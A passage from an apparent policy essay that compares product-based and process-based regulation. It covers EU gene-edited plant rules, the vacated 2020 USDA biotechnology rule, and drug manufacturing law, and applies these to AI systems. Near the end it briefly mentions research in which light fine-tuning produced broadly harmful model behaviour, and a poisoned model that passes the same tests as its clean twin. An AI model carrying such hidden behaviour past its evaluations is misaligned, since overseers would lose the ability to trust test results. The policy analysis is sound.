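The rule on herbicide tolerance is odder. Parliament and the Council put every plant edited to tolerate herbicides in category 2, because growing such plants badly can produce resistant weeds or increase spraying. They acknowledge in the preamble that these effects can occur "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance stays outside GMO law. If these risks justify the rule, it should cover both kinds of plant.

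### America's rules on what a plant is

The United States began from the opposite principle, that a product's risk depends on what it is, whatever technique produced it. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which created no new law for genetic engineering and left agencies to judge the products under statutes they already enforced. The Food and Drug Administration regulated foods, the Environmental Protection Agency regulated pesticides, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulated plants that might be pests.

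USDA's own regulations never fully followed the theory. From 1987 they covered an engineered plant if its developer had used genetic material from a plant pest, such as *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes plant tumours and is commonly used to insert genes. In 2011 USDA concluded that these rules did not cover a herbicide-tolerant bluegrass from the lawn-care company Scotts, because Scotts had inserted the genes with a gene gun and used no pest DNA. The same kind of grass would have needed a permit if Scotts had used *Agrobacterium*.

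USDA announced work on a replacement in 2004, published a proposal in 2008, and issued a final rule in May 2020, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024). The rule exempted plants whose modifications could also have been achieved by conventional breeding, and the EU has since decided to do much the same. Close to 100 engineered plants became exempt, according to Main's *Court Rules USDA’s GE Crop Rules Break Law, Must Be Reworked* (2024).

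Farm and environmental groups sued, and on December 2, 2024 Judge James Donato vacated the whole rule. He did so because the department had reached its decision arbitrarily, without deciding that regulators ought to look at process. As Hess reports in *New court ruling overturns USDA rule on genetic engineering in plants*, the department had thought for over a decade that it should include its powers over noxious weeds in these regulations, then did the opposite without addressing its own earlier concerns. Donato also found significant errors in the exemptions for changes that conventional breeding could achieve.

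The dispute about weeds matters for the comparison with AI because it shows that a rule can attach to the product and still examine the wrong feature of it. Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture* explains that, under the 2020 approach, an engineered plant counted as a noxious weed only if its ordinary counterpart was one. A harmless grass modified to become invasive would therefore not have counted as a noxious weed.

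Seventeen days after the ruling, the department announced that it was returning to its earlier system, and it reopened the old procedures between January and March 2025. Confirmations issued before December 2 remained valid, according to *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* by APHIS, the USDA agency in charge. A breeder without a confirmation had to start again under the older rules, even if another breeder already had one for an identical plant.

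### How far the comparison holds for AI

Like the two wheat plants, the bank's twin scorecards can be told apart only by their paperwork. A dishonest firm can easily evade a rule that depends on this difference, while an honest firm has to spend significant money to comply.

Europe's exemption would also work quite well for AI. A plant falls in category 1 if conventional methods could have produced it, and a scorecard could likewise be exempt if a committee could have written it. A committee plainly could have written one with three weights. The European Central Bank's request to take plain regressions off the high-risk list is similarly based on the finished formula.

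Equivalence is only a reason to treat two things alike, though, and doesn't settle how strictly to regulate them. The EU considers conventional plants safe enough to leave alone, so it treats edited plants that match them the same way. Nobody has established that loan officers' formulas are safe. A legislator who accepts that the scorecards are equivalent could exempt both, or cover both as Colorado does in its 2026 act.

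For large models the comparison mostly fails. People could not have written billions of weights by hand, so there is no conventional product to match. Inspectors with access to a model's weights can read every number, just as they can read a plant's DNA, but in neither case can they fully predict the result. Plant regulators can, however, rely on what is known about the parent plant. A potato with twenty small changes is still very close to a potato, and people have grown and eaten potatoes for thousands of years. A new frontier model has no relative with a record like that.

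A fine-tuned model does have a parent, but a rule that counts changes, or compute, assumes that small changes have small effects. The dispute about plants is a warning against that assumption. Testbiotech's *New study confirms fundamental differences between new genetic engineering and conventional breeding*, from a German campaign group critical of genetic engineering, argues that CRISPR can have effects unlike those of conventional breeding, mostly regardless of how many mutations there are. The EU's food safety experts have been much less worried. For models, however, there is already evidence that small changes can have large effects, because Betley and colleagues produced broadly harmful behaviour with very little training.

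An inspector who has the formula for a bank's scorecard learns nothing more about how it will treat an applicant by finding out where the weights came from. Training history can matter for large models such as the poisoned model and its clean twin, because if two models pass the same tests, their training records may be the best evidence of how they will differ later.

Medicines are a better guide for products like that, because the law controls both the drug and the way it is made. Ball and Ramakrishnan use medicines as their example of rules that attach to a product, and they are right about approval, which each drug needs. But American law also treats a drug as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even when nothing is wrong with the tablets. This is because testing a tablet destroys it, so inspectors rely on samples. If 1% of a batch is contaminated, a sample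 of 20 tablets will miss the problem about 82% of the time. Control of the process matters even more for biological drugs, which come from living cells and are too complex for a laboratory to characterise completely. A large model resembles these more than it resembles aspirin, which a rival can copy and prove identical. The comparison is limited because a drug company makes the same product repeatedly and can check each batch against the one that went through clinical trials, whereas a developer trains each large model once and has no earlier batch to compare it with.
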